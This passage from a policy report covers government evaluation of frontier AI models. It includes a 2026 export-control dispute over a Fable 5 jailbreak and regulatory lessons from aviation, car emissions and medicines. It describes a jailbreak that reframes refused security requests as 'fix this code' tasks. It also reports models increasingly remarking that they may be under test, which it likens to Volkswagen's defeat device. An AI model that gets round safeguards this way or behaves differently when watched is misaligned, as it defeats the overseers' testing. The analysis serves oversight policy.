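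Agencies do not always share what they have. In April 2026, the NSA was reportedly using Mythos Preview while CISA had no access to it, although CISA is responsible for protecting civilian networks. The NSA also has a conflict of interest. It gathers intelligence by getting into foreign computers, so it may sometimes prefer to keep a flaw secret when a defender would want it patched. The clearinghouse in Executive Order 14409 brings the Treasury and CISA into decisions about fixing flaws, which may help.

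It is unknown how much this secret knowledge has improved government tests. The public results from GPT-5.5 came from simulated networks and practice tasks that a good private company could also have built. The NSA's benchmark may contain something better, but it is classified, so outsiders can't tell.

### When models become more capable than their testers

Even an office with enough money and full access might eventually be unable to judge the models it tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that government understanding may fail once models become more capable than their overseers.

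UK AISI is already running short of hacking tasks hard enough to test the best models. To measure how long a task models can complete, it needs tasks that they sometimes fail. Its longest hacking task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six would take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task. Without the limit, the best models succeed so often that UK AISI can't calculate how long a task they could handle. Longer tasks are slow to prepare, since timing a person on a month-long task takes a month. UK AISI has only a few human timings even for its six longest tasks.

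Marking models' answers also becomes harder. People with doctorates averaged 38% on UK AISI's biology questions, and the best models score up to 60% more. An examiner who would get most of the questions wrong cannot mark a new answer by judgement alone. Remarks that the model may be in a test are also becoming more common in models' output. Apollo Research found clear remarks of this kind in 22.1% of its samples from GPT-5.5, compared with 17.3% for an early version of GPT-5.4 and 11.7% for an early version of GPT-5.3-Codex.

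Testers can sometimes check a model's work without matching its skill. They can see whether a model has taken over a simulated network, and a laboratory can try out a set of instructions that nobody on its staff could have written. Computer programs can check some mathematical proofs line by line. These methods work when someone has already thought of the task. They help much less with deciding which dangers to look for, and a more capable model is most likely to surprise people with a danger they hadn't thought to test for.

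Testers could ask other AI models to suggest dangers, write harder tasks and mark the answers. UK AISI already uses a model to score some laboratory instructions, and tests a selection of them in practice. As the work gets harder, it will be able to test a smaller share in practice, and its conclusions will depend more on models that it also cannot fully assess.

Companies would have the same difficulty, because their staff are no more able than government experts to follow work beyond human skill. Government tests and company reports would both become less reliable, so the reports would be no better a substitute for testing. Officials who had only the reports would also have fewer ways of noticing the problem. UK AISI could tell that its longest tasks had become too easy because its own staff had set them and watched the models finish.

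## The June 2026 US restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI models

On June 12, 2026, the US government acted for the first time to limit the release of a frontier model. Officials had access to government testers, advance notice of the release, and a report describing a specific weakness. But they and the developer, Anthropic, had no agreed way to decide how serious the weakness was.

### From release to restriction

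On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 went to the public with safeguards against dangerous hacking requests, while Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a small number of trusted organisations for defensive work. A source close to Anthropic said that the company had told the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

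Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a jailbreak in Fable 5 and told Anthropic. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak to White House officials on a call about something else, and that they referred him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that the hacking abilities of all frontier models worried him. *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (Cai and Haslett, 2026) quotes a source who said Amazon was answering a government request for feedback. At least five other companies called officials.

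| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| June 9 | Anthropic releases Fable 5 and Mythos 5 |
| June 11 | Jassy tells officials about the jailbreak |
| June 12 | Officials ask Anthropic to act; the export-control letter arrives at 5:21 pm; both models are offline by about 10 pm |
| June 14–15 | Anthropic's technical staff meet officials in Washington |
| June 26 | The Commerce Department lets listed organisations use Mythos 5 again; OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 to selected partners only |
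| June 30 | The Commerce Department lifts the controls on both Anthropic models |
| July 1 | Anthropic restores public access to Fable 5 |
| Early July | OpenAI announces a wide release of GPT-5.6 |

The two sides describe June 12 differently. David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that he refused (Tom's Hardware, *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*, 2026). Sources close to Anthropic said officials gave the company 90 minutes to take the models down without explaining the threat, and that it never refused to fix anything. Both accounts may be sincere, because Amodei argued on the calls that the bypass was too narrow to matter much, and officials who thought it urgent could easily have heard that as a refusal.

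OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026) that it limited the model to a small group of partners at the government's request and told officials who the partners were. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) describe a stricter arrangement, in which the government had to clear customers first. GPT-5.6 was still on hold on July 3, after the controls on Anthropic had ended, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026).

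### Which models and which people the order covered

In a letter to Anthropic, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before the company could supply "the Mythos or Fable models" to any foreign country or to any "foreign person" anywhere, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's report on the text. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) also names both models. The order therefore covered both and did not forbid Americans in the United States to use them. Some accounts call it a ban on Fable 5, others call it a ban on Mythos, and some imply that it applied to everyone.

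Under export rules, letting a foreign national use a controlled technology inside the United States counts as an export. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, including Americans. Axios reports that when Amodei told Lutnick the letter effectively meant taking the models offline, Lutnick replied that this was the goal.

The legal instrument was an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs an export licence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) notes that the Commerce Department regularly sends such letters to companies selling chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, but had never sent one this broad. Charlie Bullock, of the Institute for Law and AI, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground" because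 Congress had not written these powers for AI systems open to the public. Executive Order 14409, signed ten days earlier, gave officials no power to stop a release.

### What each side said it knew

The letter gave no reasons. A White House spokesperson told The Atlantic, in *The White House Is Ratcheting Up Its War Against Anthropic*, that the jailbreak "was very serious". According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, administration officials went further, saying Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the more advanced model's full hacking abilities. A White House official told Cai and Haslett that the administration had consulted the NSA about Amazon's findings and felt it had "proof".

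Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation. S&P Global (2026) reports that he pointed to CAISI when asked whether his bureau had done the analysis. The government has not published that evaluation, and it is unclear how much of it officials had finished before sending the letter.

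Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It found a report that it believed was the basis of the order and shared it with Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who sits on a Commerce Department advisory committee. Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense* gives her account of the report. The report's researchers gave Fable 5 code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted, and asked it to review the code for security issues. When it refused, they asked it to "fix this code" and, through several manual steps, turned its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris considered this ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

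Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) acknowledges that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic then repeated the exercise on at least eight other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

This is strong evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave attackers nothing new, but weaker evidence that the technique was harmless. The researchers used known or planted flaws, which less capable models can also find, so the comparison does not show what Fable 5 would have done if asked to "fix" software with a flaw only a Mythos-class model could spot. Dozens of security specialists signed an open letter arguing that the reported abilities were not unique to Fable 5, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, but Moussouris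 wrote that her colleagues had not yet read the Amazon paper.

UK AISI, a government laboratory, had already reported a finding that sounds worse. It was among the testers who tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch. On June 9, its red-team lead, Xander Davies, wrote that his team got malicious answers to single questions within a few hours. After two more days, its jailbreak sometimes worked for several steps of a malicious task, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Anthropic could still truthfully say that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It is not known whether UK AISI's finding influenced the American decision.

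Officials may also have had reasons unrelated to Amazon's report. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the NSA had been pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Anthropic had given the government a list of 111 organisations that would get an earlier Mythos model, then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. Semafor reported that the government suspected a China-linked group of using the jailbreak, though its evidence was unclear and Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

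### Why nobody could grade the jailbreak

Security specialists grade software flaws on a shared scale, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. AI developers had no equivalent for jailbreaks, although almost every model can be jailbroken. Sacks judged this jailbreak by the safeguard it bypassed, and argued that a bypass letting people operate a cyberweapon could hardly be minor. Anthropic judged it by what an attacker would gain over other available tools, which it said was nothing. Because they used different standards, the two sides could have agreed on every technical fact and still disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was.

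After the controls ended, Anthropic published a draft scale from CJS-0, for a finding of no real consequence, to CJS-4, for a critical one. It scores a jailbreak on four questions:

- How far does it take an attacker beyond existing tools?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
- How much effort does it take to turn it into a working attack?
- How easily can an attacker find out about it?

Reviewers add up the scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. If the answer to the first question is "no further", scoring stops at CJS-0. Amazon's technique might score high on the fourth question, since "fix this code" is an obvious thing to type, but on Anthropic's evidence, scoring would stop at the first.

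The draft illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a severe flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak would have been very serious if it had let a model find Log4Shell before anyone else could. The same jailbreak would be rated CJS-0 today, because every security scanner detects the flaw.

This is a sensible way to decide which findings to fix first, but it has a weakness as a public standard. If one company releases a powerful model with poor safeguards, similar jailbreaks of every other company's models get a lower severity rating, even though the public is in more danger. Whoever applies the scale also needs to know what the jailbroken model and its rivals can do, and a government without its own tests would have to rely on the developer's assessment.

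### Whether better expertise would have avoided the action

Technical staff with access to several companies' models could have repeated Amazon's exercise on GPT-5.5 within hours, as Anthropic had done by the evening of June 12. Officials would then have known that removing Fable 5 would leave the demonstrated ability available elsewhere, and they might have asked for a fix within days instead of a withdrawal within 90 minutes. One source told Axios that a framework for grading jailbreaks might have avoided the export controls.

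But the government had experts who could have done this. The NSA looked at Amazon's findings, and CAISI already worked with Anthropic and OpenAI. A US official said that CAISI and the NSA found Anthropic's first changes inadequate and demanded more. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI could have resolved the apparent conflict by publishing its results, but the White House had reportedly told it to stop publishing.

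More expertise would probably have made the order narrower or shorter, but it would not have removed the NSA's earlier concerns or the distrust left by Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. OpenAI is a partial comparison. It had no such dispute, and officials had announced no jailbreak of GPT-5.6, but they still asked the company to limit access. An administration official had said on June 13 that any model at the level of Mythos or above would need to go through the government, and GPT-5.6 Sol was competitive with Mythos Preview on one hacking benchmark. A grudge against Anthropic is therefore less likely to be the whole explanation, although officials threatened Anthropic with criminal penalties and only made a request of OpenAI.

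### Whether a reporting law would have been enough

The Biden order that President Trump revoked in 2025 required developers to share safety test results, including whether anyone could trick a model into bypassing its safeguards. Axios points out that Amazon raised this kind of problem.

A report filed before June 9 could not have included a jailbreak that Amazon found afterwards. It could have said that narrow jailbreaks were possible and that universal ones would probably be found eventually, but Anthropic had already said this publicly at launch. Information about the new jailbreak reached the government within two days of the release, although no law required anyone to report it. Officials lacked a way to interpret that information, and another report from Anthropic would not have given them one.

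If every developer had been required to report its known jailbreaks for a year beforehand, officials could have compared Amazon's finding with dozens of others and seen whether it was unusual. They would still have needed reports consistent enough to compare and people able to compare them.

### Whether the action worked as a precaution

The action led Anthropic to train a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic said the classifier blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. A persistent attacker would probably still get through eventually, but Anthropic says the few answers that get through are not detailed enough to help, and its monitoring might catch someone who kept trying.

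Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. These promises probably matter more than the classifier because they cover future models. But they are voluntary, and Anthropic published them on the day it could offer its product again.

Nobody has reported a serious attack using Fable 5 before, during or after the shutdown. That could mean the precaution worked, or that there was little to prevent. According to Anthropic's evidence, anyone wanting to do what Amazon had demonstrated could have used another model throughout those 18 days. The shutdown might still have stopped stronger jailbreaks that someone could have found in the meantime, a risk that UK AISI's early progress makes more than theoretical.

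The drawbacks of the restrictions are clearer. Defenders lost access to Mythos 5 along with everyone else, and the new classifier blocks more harmless coding requests. Strict safeguards have hindered defenders too. In a letter released by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), five senators noted that the company that OpenAI's models broke into in July had to investigate with a Chinese model because an American one kept refusing. The senators accepted that officials may have had real security concerns in June, but objected that nobody could tell what standard the officials had applied. The restrictions also applied only to models that companies were offering to customers, so they would not have covered the internal research model mainly behind the July break-in.

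### What developers may have learned

Anton Leicht and Alasdair Phillips-Robins of the Carnegie Endowment think improvised decisions will work less well next time. In *The Next Mythos Moments* (2026), they call the Mythos models a fairly easy case, because defenders with early access could patch software within weeks. Vaccines and stocks of protective equipment take far longer to prepare, so officials would need earlier warning of a model that could help make a biological weapon. Yet an executive who found such a capability and remembered the June restrictions "might think twice about approaching the administration". They warn of "governance by streetlight", in which officials act on what they happen to hear about and miss what companies conceal.

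The economic models support the same conclusion, since companies in them withhold more of their worst results when reporting does them more harm. If companies expect a candid report to lead to a sudden ban, that adds to the harm they expect from reporting. Clear rules and a right of appeal would reduce this expected harm without taking away the power to block a model.

Companies have not obviously become less open since the restrictions. Anthropic disclosed its own models' break-ins in July and August, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called the government's review of GPT-5.6 "a very productive process". His public praise is weak evidence of what OpenAI would volunteer in private, because he spoke the day after the company announced the model's wide release and would need officials' goodwill for the next one. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had written that this kind of process should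 not become the long-term default.

The Economist's *America should not imprison frontier AI* criticised the administration for making up rules as it went along and bargaining with companies over individual models. It proposed that elected leaders decide how much risk to accept and that industry bodies do the testing under government supervision, as in finance and electric power. An agreed standard would have helped in June, but a supervisor would still have had to decide whether Amazon or Anthropic was right about the jailbreak.

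The episode shows that government testers and a cooperative developer are not enough to produce an orderly decision. A single case cannot establish how often officials will overreact or companies will hide things, especially one so entangled with a personal and political feud. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not come forward voluntarily. That threat gives companies much more reason to submit the models they plan to sell than to disclose the ones they keep in-house.

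## Lessons from aviation, car emissions and medicines

In June 2026, officials had to judge a jailbreak without an agreed standard and with almost no practice. Regulators of aircraft, cars and medicines have had standards, specialist staff and the power to block a product for decades, yet they rely heavily on tests that companies run. Investigators have studied several of these regulators' failures closely enough to show what the regulators knew and what they missed.

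### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an aircraft design before airlines can use it, but it lets manufacturers do much of the checking. Boeing had a unit of about 1,500 people to certify designs on the agency's behalf. The FAA office overseeing that unit had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), a study by experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

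The 737 MAX was an update of an older aircraft. Its larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. Faulty sensor readings triggered MCAS repeatedly on two flights, one in October 2018 and one in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

The FAA initially kept 58 of the 93 certification plans for itself, and it oversaw the flight controls, including MCAS, for several years before delegating them to Boeing, according to the *Official Report of the Special Committee* (Special Committee to Review the FAA's Aircraft Certification Process, 2020). Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns, but during those years it extended the system to low speeds and gave it more power to move the tail surface that controls the nose. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had not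 updated its safety assessment to cover the change. FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents Boeing submitted which sensor signals MCAS used or how far it could move the tail surface. The Department of Transportation's inspector general concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Boeing also had information it did not give the FAA. In a 2012 simulator session, one of its test pilots took more than ten seconds to respond to an unexpected MCAS activation and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the test. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found no evidence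 that any of them told the agency. Boeing had no legal duty to report the result. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of the authorised employees who responded said they felt "undue pressure".

Some of the concealment was criminal. In January 2017, a Boeing employee told the FAA group that sets pilot training requirements to "Delete MCAS" from its report because the software operated "way outside the normal operating envelope", according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. The Boeing Company* (2021). Boeing later admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the group about the speeds at which MCAS could operate. According to the department's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, the company agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, including a criminal penalty of $243.6 million. Most of the rest was compensation for airlines.

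Honest reporting would not have been enough, because Boeing had also misunderstood its own aircraft. Its engineers assumed that pilots would correct the aircraft after each activation of MCAS, and they did not adequately consider that a false sensor reading would also set off other alarms and distract the crew. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that more FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. It also found that the FAA had very few certification staff who specialised in how people respond to machines.

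But government involvement alone was not enough. The FAA included MCAS in its own flight tests, and its inspectors shared Boeing's mistaken assumption that a malfunction would look like a familiar fault that pilots already knew how to handle. The rules did not require anyone to test a mechanical failure combined with a human error.

The Special Committee defended the system as a whole and warned against dismantling delegation, noting that deaths on US airlines had fallen from 80.9 per 100 million passengers in 1996 to 0.6 in 2019. This comparison makes the system look somewhat better than it was, because 1996 was an unusually deadly year and the figures exclude the two MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Still, the long improvement is good evidence that company staff can do much of the checking under an experienced regulator. The committee also found that Boeing and the FAA had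 followed the certification process. The international reviewers largely agreed, but warned that as aircraft systems become more complex, complying with every rule does not necessarily make them safe.

After the second crash, the FAA took over the final inspection of each new 737 MAX. A panel still flew off one in January 2024. In September 2025, the FAA and Boeing began doing the inspections in alternate weeks. Their findings were similar, so the FAA let Boeing take over again in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*). An AI office could likewise run some of a developer's tests itself and compare the results. Matching results would be a reason to trust the developer's testing, but they would not reveal a danger that the tests did not cover.

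### Volkswagen's diesel cars

Volkswagen's deception worked even though a government laboratory could repeat the official test. The company fitted its diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only during the test. On the road, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs, at up to 40 times the legal limit, according to the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA)'s *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*. Yacobucci (2015) reports that, according to the EPA, Volkswagen admitted installing the software in nearly half a million cars. The cars were from model years 2009 to 2015, according to the California Air Resources Board's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*.

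Repeating the official laboratory test could not have exposed the problem, because the cars did pass it. More runs would only have measured more precisely how the cars behaved under test conditions.

In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University, working with the International Council on Clean Transportation, measured emissions from Volkswagen diesels on the road and found far more pollution than in laboratory tests. Federal and California officials investigated and refused to certify the company's 2016 diesels until it explained the difference. In September 2015, Volkswagen admitted that its cars had a second set of engine controls "intended to run only during certification testing", according to DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations*. Outside researchers had found the discrepancy, but Volkswagen explained it only after regulators withheld approval.

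A week after announcing the violations, the EPA told carmakers that it was adding tests to find such software, according to The Auto Channel's *EPA Update on Recent Volkswagen Announcement* (2015). The European Union began requiring road tests for new car models in 2017.

Evaluation awareness creates a similar problem for AI testers, with some important differences. Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software deliberately, so at least some employees knew about it and could have reported it. A model may learn to recognise tests without anyone at the developer intending it, in which case a whistleblower would have nothing to reveal. Road testers also knew which gas to measure and could obtain the cars without Volkswagen's help. Outsiders can test a released AI model in realistic conditions, but they need the developer's permission to test one used only internally.

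### Medicines

Drug companies also test their own products, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) employs people who can redo much of the analysis. A company must send the FDA its trial plan before it first gives a new drug to people, and the FDA can stop the trial. When the company applies for approval, it submits data on individual patients as well as its conclusions. The FDA's doctors, statisticians and pharmacologists examine the data, and its inspectors can visit the trial sites.

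An invented example shows why the patient data matter. Suppose 1,000 people take a drug and 1,000 take a placebo. In the drug group, 300 drop out and 420 of the remaining 700 improve. In the placebo group, 100 drop out and 450 of the remaining 900 improve. Among people who finished the trial, the drug appears better, by 60% to 50%. But if a reviewer counts everyone who started and treats those who dropped out as not having improved, the drug appears worse, by 42% to 45%. A company could report only the first comparison without saying anything false.

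This kind of review is expensive. The FDA's drug centre has several thousand staff, and a company pays more than $4 million to submit an application with clinical data. After a 60-day check that the application is complete, the agency aims to finish a standard review of a new drug in ten months and a priority review in six.

The FDA's best-known success came before the present system existed. In 1960, Frances Kelsey, a new reviewer, received an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She thought the evidence of its safety was too weak and kept asking for more. While the company was trying to satisfy her, doctors abroad discovered that the drug caused severe birth defects, which affected about 10,000 babies worldwide. Kelsey could tell that the company had not shown the drug to be safe, even though she had not discovered the danger herself. But the company had already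 given thalidomide to more than 1,000 American doctors to try on patients, and some American babies were harmed. A rule that applies only from general release would similarly miss AI models already in use inside a company or by its partners.

The painkiller Vioxx shows that expert reviewers can still act too slowly. The FDA approved it in 1999. The next year, a large trial found that people taking Vioxx had more heart attacks than those taking an older painkiller. Its maker, Merck, argued that the older drug might have protected patients' hearts. The FDA had the data but had to negotiate the wording of any new warning with Merck, and the label did not change until 2002. Merck withdrew Vioxx in 2004 after another trial confirmed the risk. In 2007, Congress gave the FDA power to order label changes and further studies.

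### Which decisions could rest on company information

The table applies the five decisions that governments face over AI models to these three industries.

| Decision | Boeing 737 MAX | Volkswagen diesels | Medicines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where to set a threshold | No. Boeing's incomplete account of MCAS affected how closely the FAA examined it | Little information needed, because every car had to meet a legal limit | Little information needed, because every new drug needs approval |
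| Whether to believe a report | No. The FAA needed specialists to question Boeing's assumptions | No. Officials needed measurements from the road | Partly. Companies supply the data and the FDA reanalyses them |
| Whether to delay a release | Partly. The ten-second simulator result would have been a good reason, if the FAA had received it | No. The company's results showed nothing wrong | Often. A reviewer can refuse because the company's evidence is too weak |
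| Which defences to prepare | No. Officials planned pilot training without knowing what MCAS could do | No. The official results hid the extra pollution | Partly. Trials supply the first warnings and wider use reveals others |
| How to judge where rivals stand | Mostly. Foreign manufacturers also need approval to sell in the US | Partly. Foreign carmakers must submit results, but Volkswagen's were misleading | Mostly. Foreign companies submit the same kind of data |

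Information from companies was most useful where the company had to prove its case and officials could check the proof. The arrangement in the last row also depends on the government controlling access to the market. A foreign drugmaker sends its data to the FDA because it wants to sell to Americans, whereas a foreign AI developer can put an open-weight model online without anyone's permission.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks

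The FAA approves a particular aircraft design, and the FDA approves a particular drug at stated doses for stated uses. An AI model has no comparable list of uses, and it can gain abilities when someone trains it further or connects it to new tools. Even the FAA struggled with a product that changed during its review. Reviewers found no documented safety analysis of MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's flight-control software, after Revision C of its requirements, but the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. Developers may change an AI model much more often.

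A reviewer also knows what to check when a product has a stated use. If a company claims that a drug lowers blood pressure, the FDA knows which measurements to reanalyse, although it must still look for side effects. For a general-purpose model, officials first have to think of the dangerous tasks to test.

A rare failure may not stay rare when people look for it deliberately. A drug trial of 3,000 people has only about a 26% chance of including even one case of a side effect that occurs in one patient in 10,000. That side effect remains rare after approval because patients don't try to bring it on. But attackers search for prompts that make a model dangerous, and once one of them finds such a prompt, others can reuse it.

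Officials can also reverse some mistakes more easily in the older industries. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and Merck could stop selling Vioxx. A developer can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, but not an open-weight one.

Time is another difficulty. UK AISI estimates that the length of hacking task the best models can handle doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would grow more than fourfold during a ten-month drug-style review, but by only about 16% during the 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows for testing. A long review could hold back a model until newer ones had overtaken it, but a short review leaves little time for the reanalysis that makes drug approval credible.

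### The debate over drug-style approval

In May 2026, Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, said the White House was considering an order under which AI models would be released only after being "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" (Bloomberg, *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says*, 2026). Two weeks later, Trump postponed the signing, telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" (Görgen, *Trump Abandons 'FDA for AI' Proposal*, 2026). The order he signed in June authorises no mandatory approval, and Just Security's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) describes it as ruling out an FDA for AI.

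The Cato Institute (2026) opposes the FDA model because officials could use it to punish companies they dislike. It argues that the risk is especially high for AI, which people use to create speech, and that the FDA itself could impose extra drug reviews for political reasons. This is a serious objection to giving officials wide discretion. But the administration restricted Anthropic's models in June without a drug-style system. A formal process with published standards, deadlines and appeals could limit political retaliation better than improvised orders, if officials had to follow it.

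Hassett's comparison also left out much of what makes the FDA useful. Proving safety is hard even for a drug with one stated use, and nobody yet knows what would count as proof for a general-purpose model. A more workable rule would require developers to submit their full test records, and would let government specialists reanalyse them, run further tests and delay a model if they found a specific danger. This would still require far more specialists than CAISI has.

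*An Inside Look At How To Tame Unstoppable AI* (August, 2026) proposes oversight that would not require developers to slow down. August, who audits AI systems, wants developers to register frontier models before deployment, report incidents by legal deadlines and open their test environments to independent auditors. One of August's clients was a university whose chatbot had begun opening students' personal records without needing them. Engineers fixed the fault, but no rule required them to record it. August calls this a near miss and finds that most organisations don't record such events.

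The 737 MAX shows how much a near miss can matter. The day before the first crash, MCAS pushed the same aircraft's nose down on another flight. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the captain later reported some of the warnings but not the use of those switches, so the next crew lacked information that could have helped them.

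Reporting an event is only useful if someone understands what the event means. After the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA knew that the aircraft could force its own nose down. It sent airlines instructions for pilots and let the plane keep flying, and the second crash followed four months later.

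## Whether restraint would cede the lead to China

Delaying an AI model might give a rival country a military advantage, a risk that was small when the 737 MAX was grounded. Many American officials and investors oppose AI rules because of this risk. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in 2023 that the greatest risk of AI was that China would achieve global dominance in it and the West would not. In 2025, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The strength of this objection depends on how large the American lead is, how much a given rule would shrink it, and whether Chinese developers would keep advancing while American ones waited.

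### Why the size of a lead matters

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race between teams to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between them. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

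Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Winning is then worth less than s − Δ to the laggard, while losing is worth (1 − e)s. The laggard has no reason to cut corners if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, which means s ≤ Δ/e

The leader can therefore maintain a safety level equal to its lead divided by the enmity (Δ/e), up to the maximum of 1. If the teams have capabilities of 1.5 and 1.2 and e is 1, that level is 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. Either doubling the lead to 0.6 or halving the enmity would cut that chance to 40%.

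This result supports people who want to protect the American lead, because a leader with a small margin has little room for caution. But in the model, the lead makes the world safer only because the leader uses it to take time for safety. If a country refused to slow down at all so that it could stay ahead, its lead would add no safety.

### When knowing about a rival helps

Armstrong and colleagues also found that teams can be safer when they know less about each other. If e is 1 and each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, a team that knows only its own capability, x, chooses a safety level of x/2. A team at 1.5 chooses 0.75, and if it wins, the chance of disaster is 25%. If it learns that its rival is at 1.4, it cuts safety to 0.1 and the chance of disaster rises to 90%. If it learns the rival is at only 0.3, it can be completely safe. Averaged over all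 possible pairs, the chance of disaster is 33% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both.

The direction can change with the circumstances. The table uses the paper's formulas for two teams. With a wider range of capabilities, skill matters more and cutting corners gains less.

| Enmity (e) | Range of capabilities | Disaster if teams know only their own capability | Disaster if they know both |
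|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 | 33% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 2 | 19% | 23% |
| 0.5 | 0 to 1 | 56% | 42% |

In all three settings, the chance of disaster is zero if no team knows any team's capability, including its own. No real developer is that ignorant, so comparing the last two columns is more useful.

In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their version, a state whose score is ahead by d wins with probability

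1 ÷ (1 + exp(−md))

where m measures how decisive a small advantage is. With a lead of 0.2, the leader wins 55% of the time if m is 1, 77% if m is 6 and 98% if m is 20. When m is low, cutting corners gains a state little, so both states are more careful. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer than private knowledge unless the race is highly decisive. In one case they worked out, with high enmity, the switch comes at m = 6.

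Nobody has measured m for AI. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a technology improves on an existing one, because developers then know how to turn effort into progress. Frontier AI partly fits this, but which skills improve still surprises developers, and one that is behind might get lucky. So a government cannot use these models of the race to determine whether publishing the state of the race would calm it or speed it up.

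Two Cold War cases illustrate both effects. By 1957, the US Air Force had privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. The United States built quickly in response. When it learned in 1961 that the estimate was wrong, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. By 1965, the United States had more than 1,000. Sputnik's launch, by contrast, correctly showed Americans that the Soviet Union led in satellites. That also sped up the race, and the first American satellite followed four months later.

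The mistaken missile estimate came from inside the government, so having official analysts doesn't guarantee good information. But those analysts had no Soviet missile to test, whereas anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model and test what it can do.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also modeled a race in which the loser can cause disasters, and found that this makes every state less careful, because each benefits less from its own caution. That version is closer to AI than the original, in which only the winner's carelessness matters, because a laggard can publish a dangerous model's parameters for anyone to use. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, another model of risky technology races, gives some reason for hope. In that model, if the competitors are only moderately hostile or the laggard is not very capable, the laggard doesn't use a risky technology until it has caught up with the leader.

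### How far behind Chinese models are

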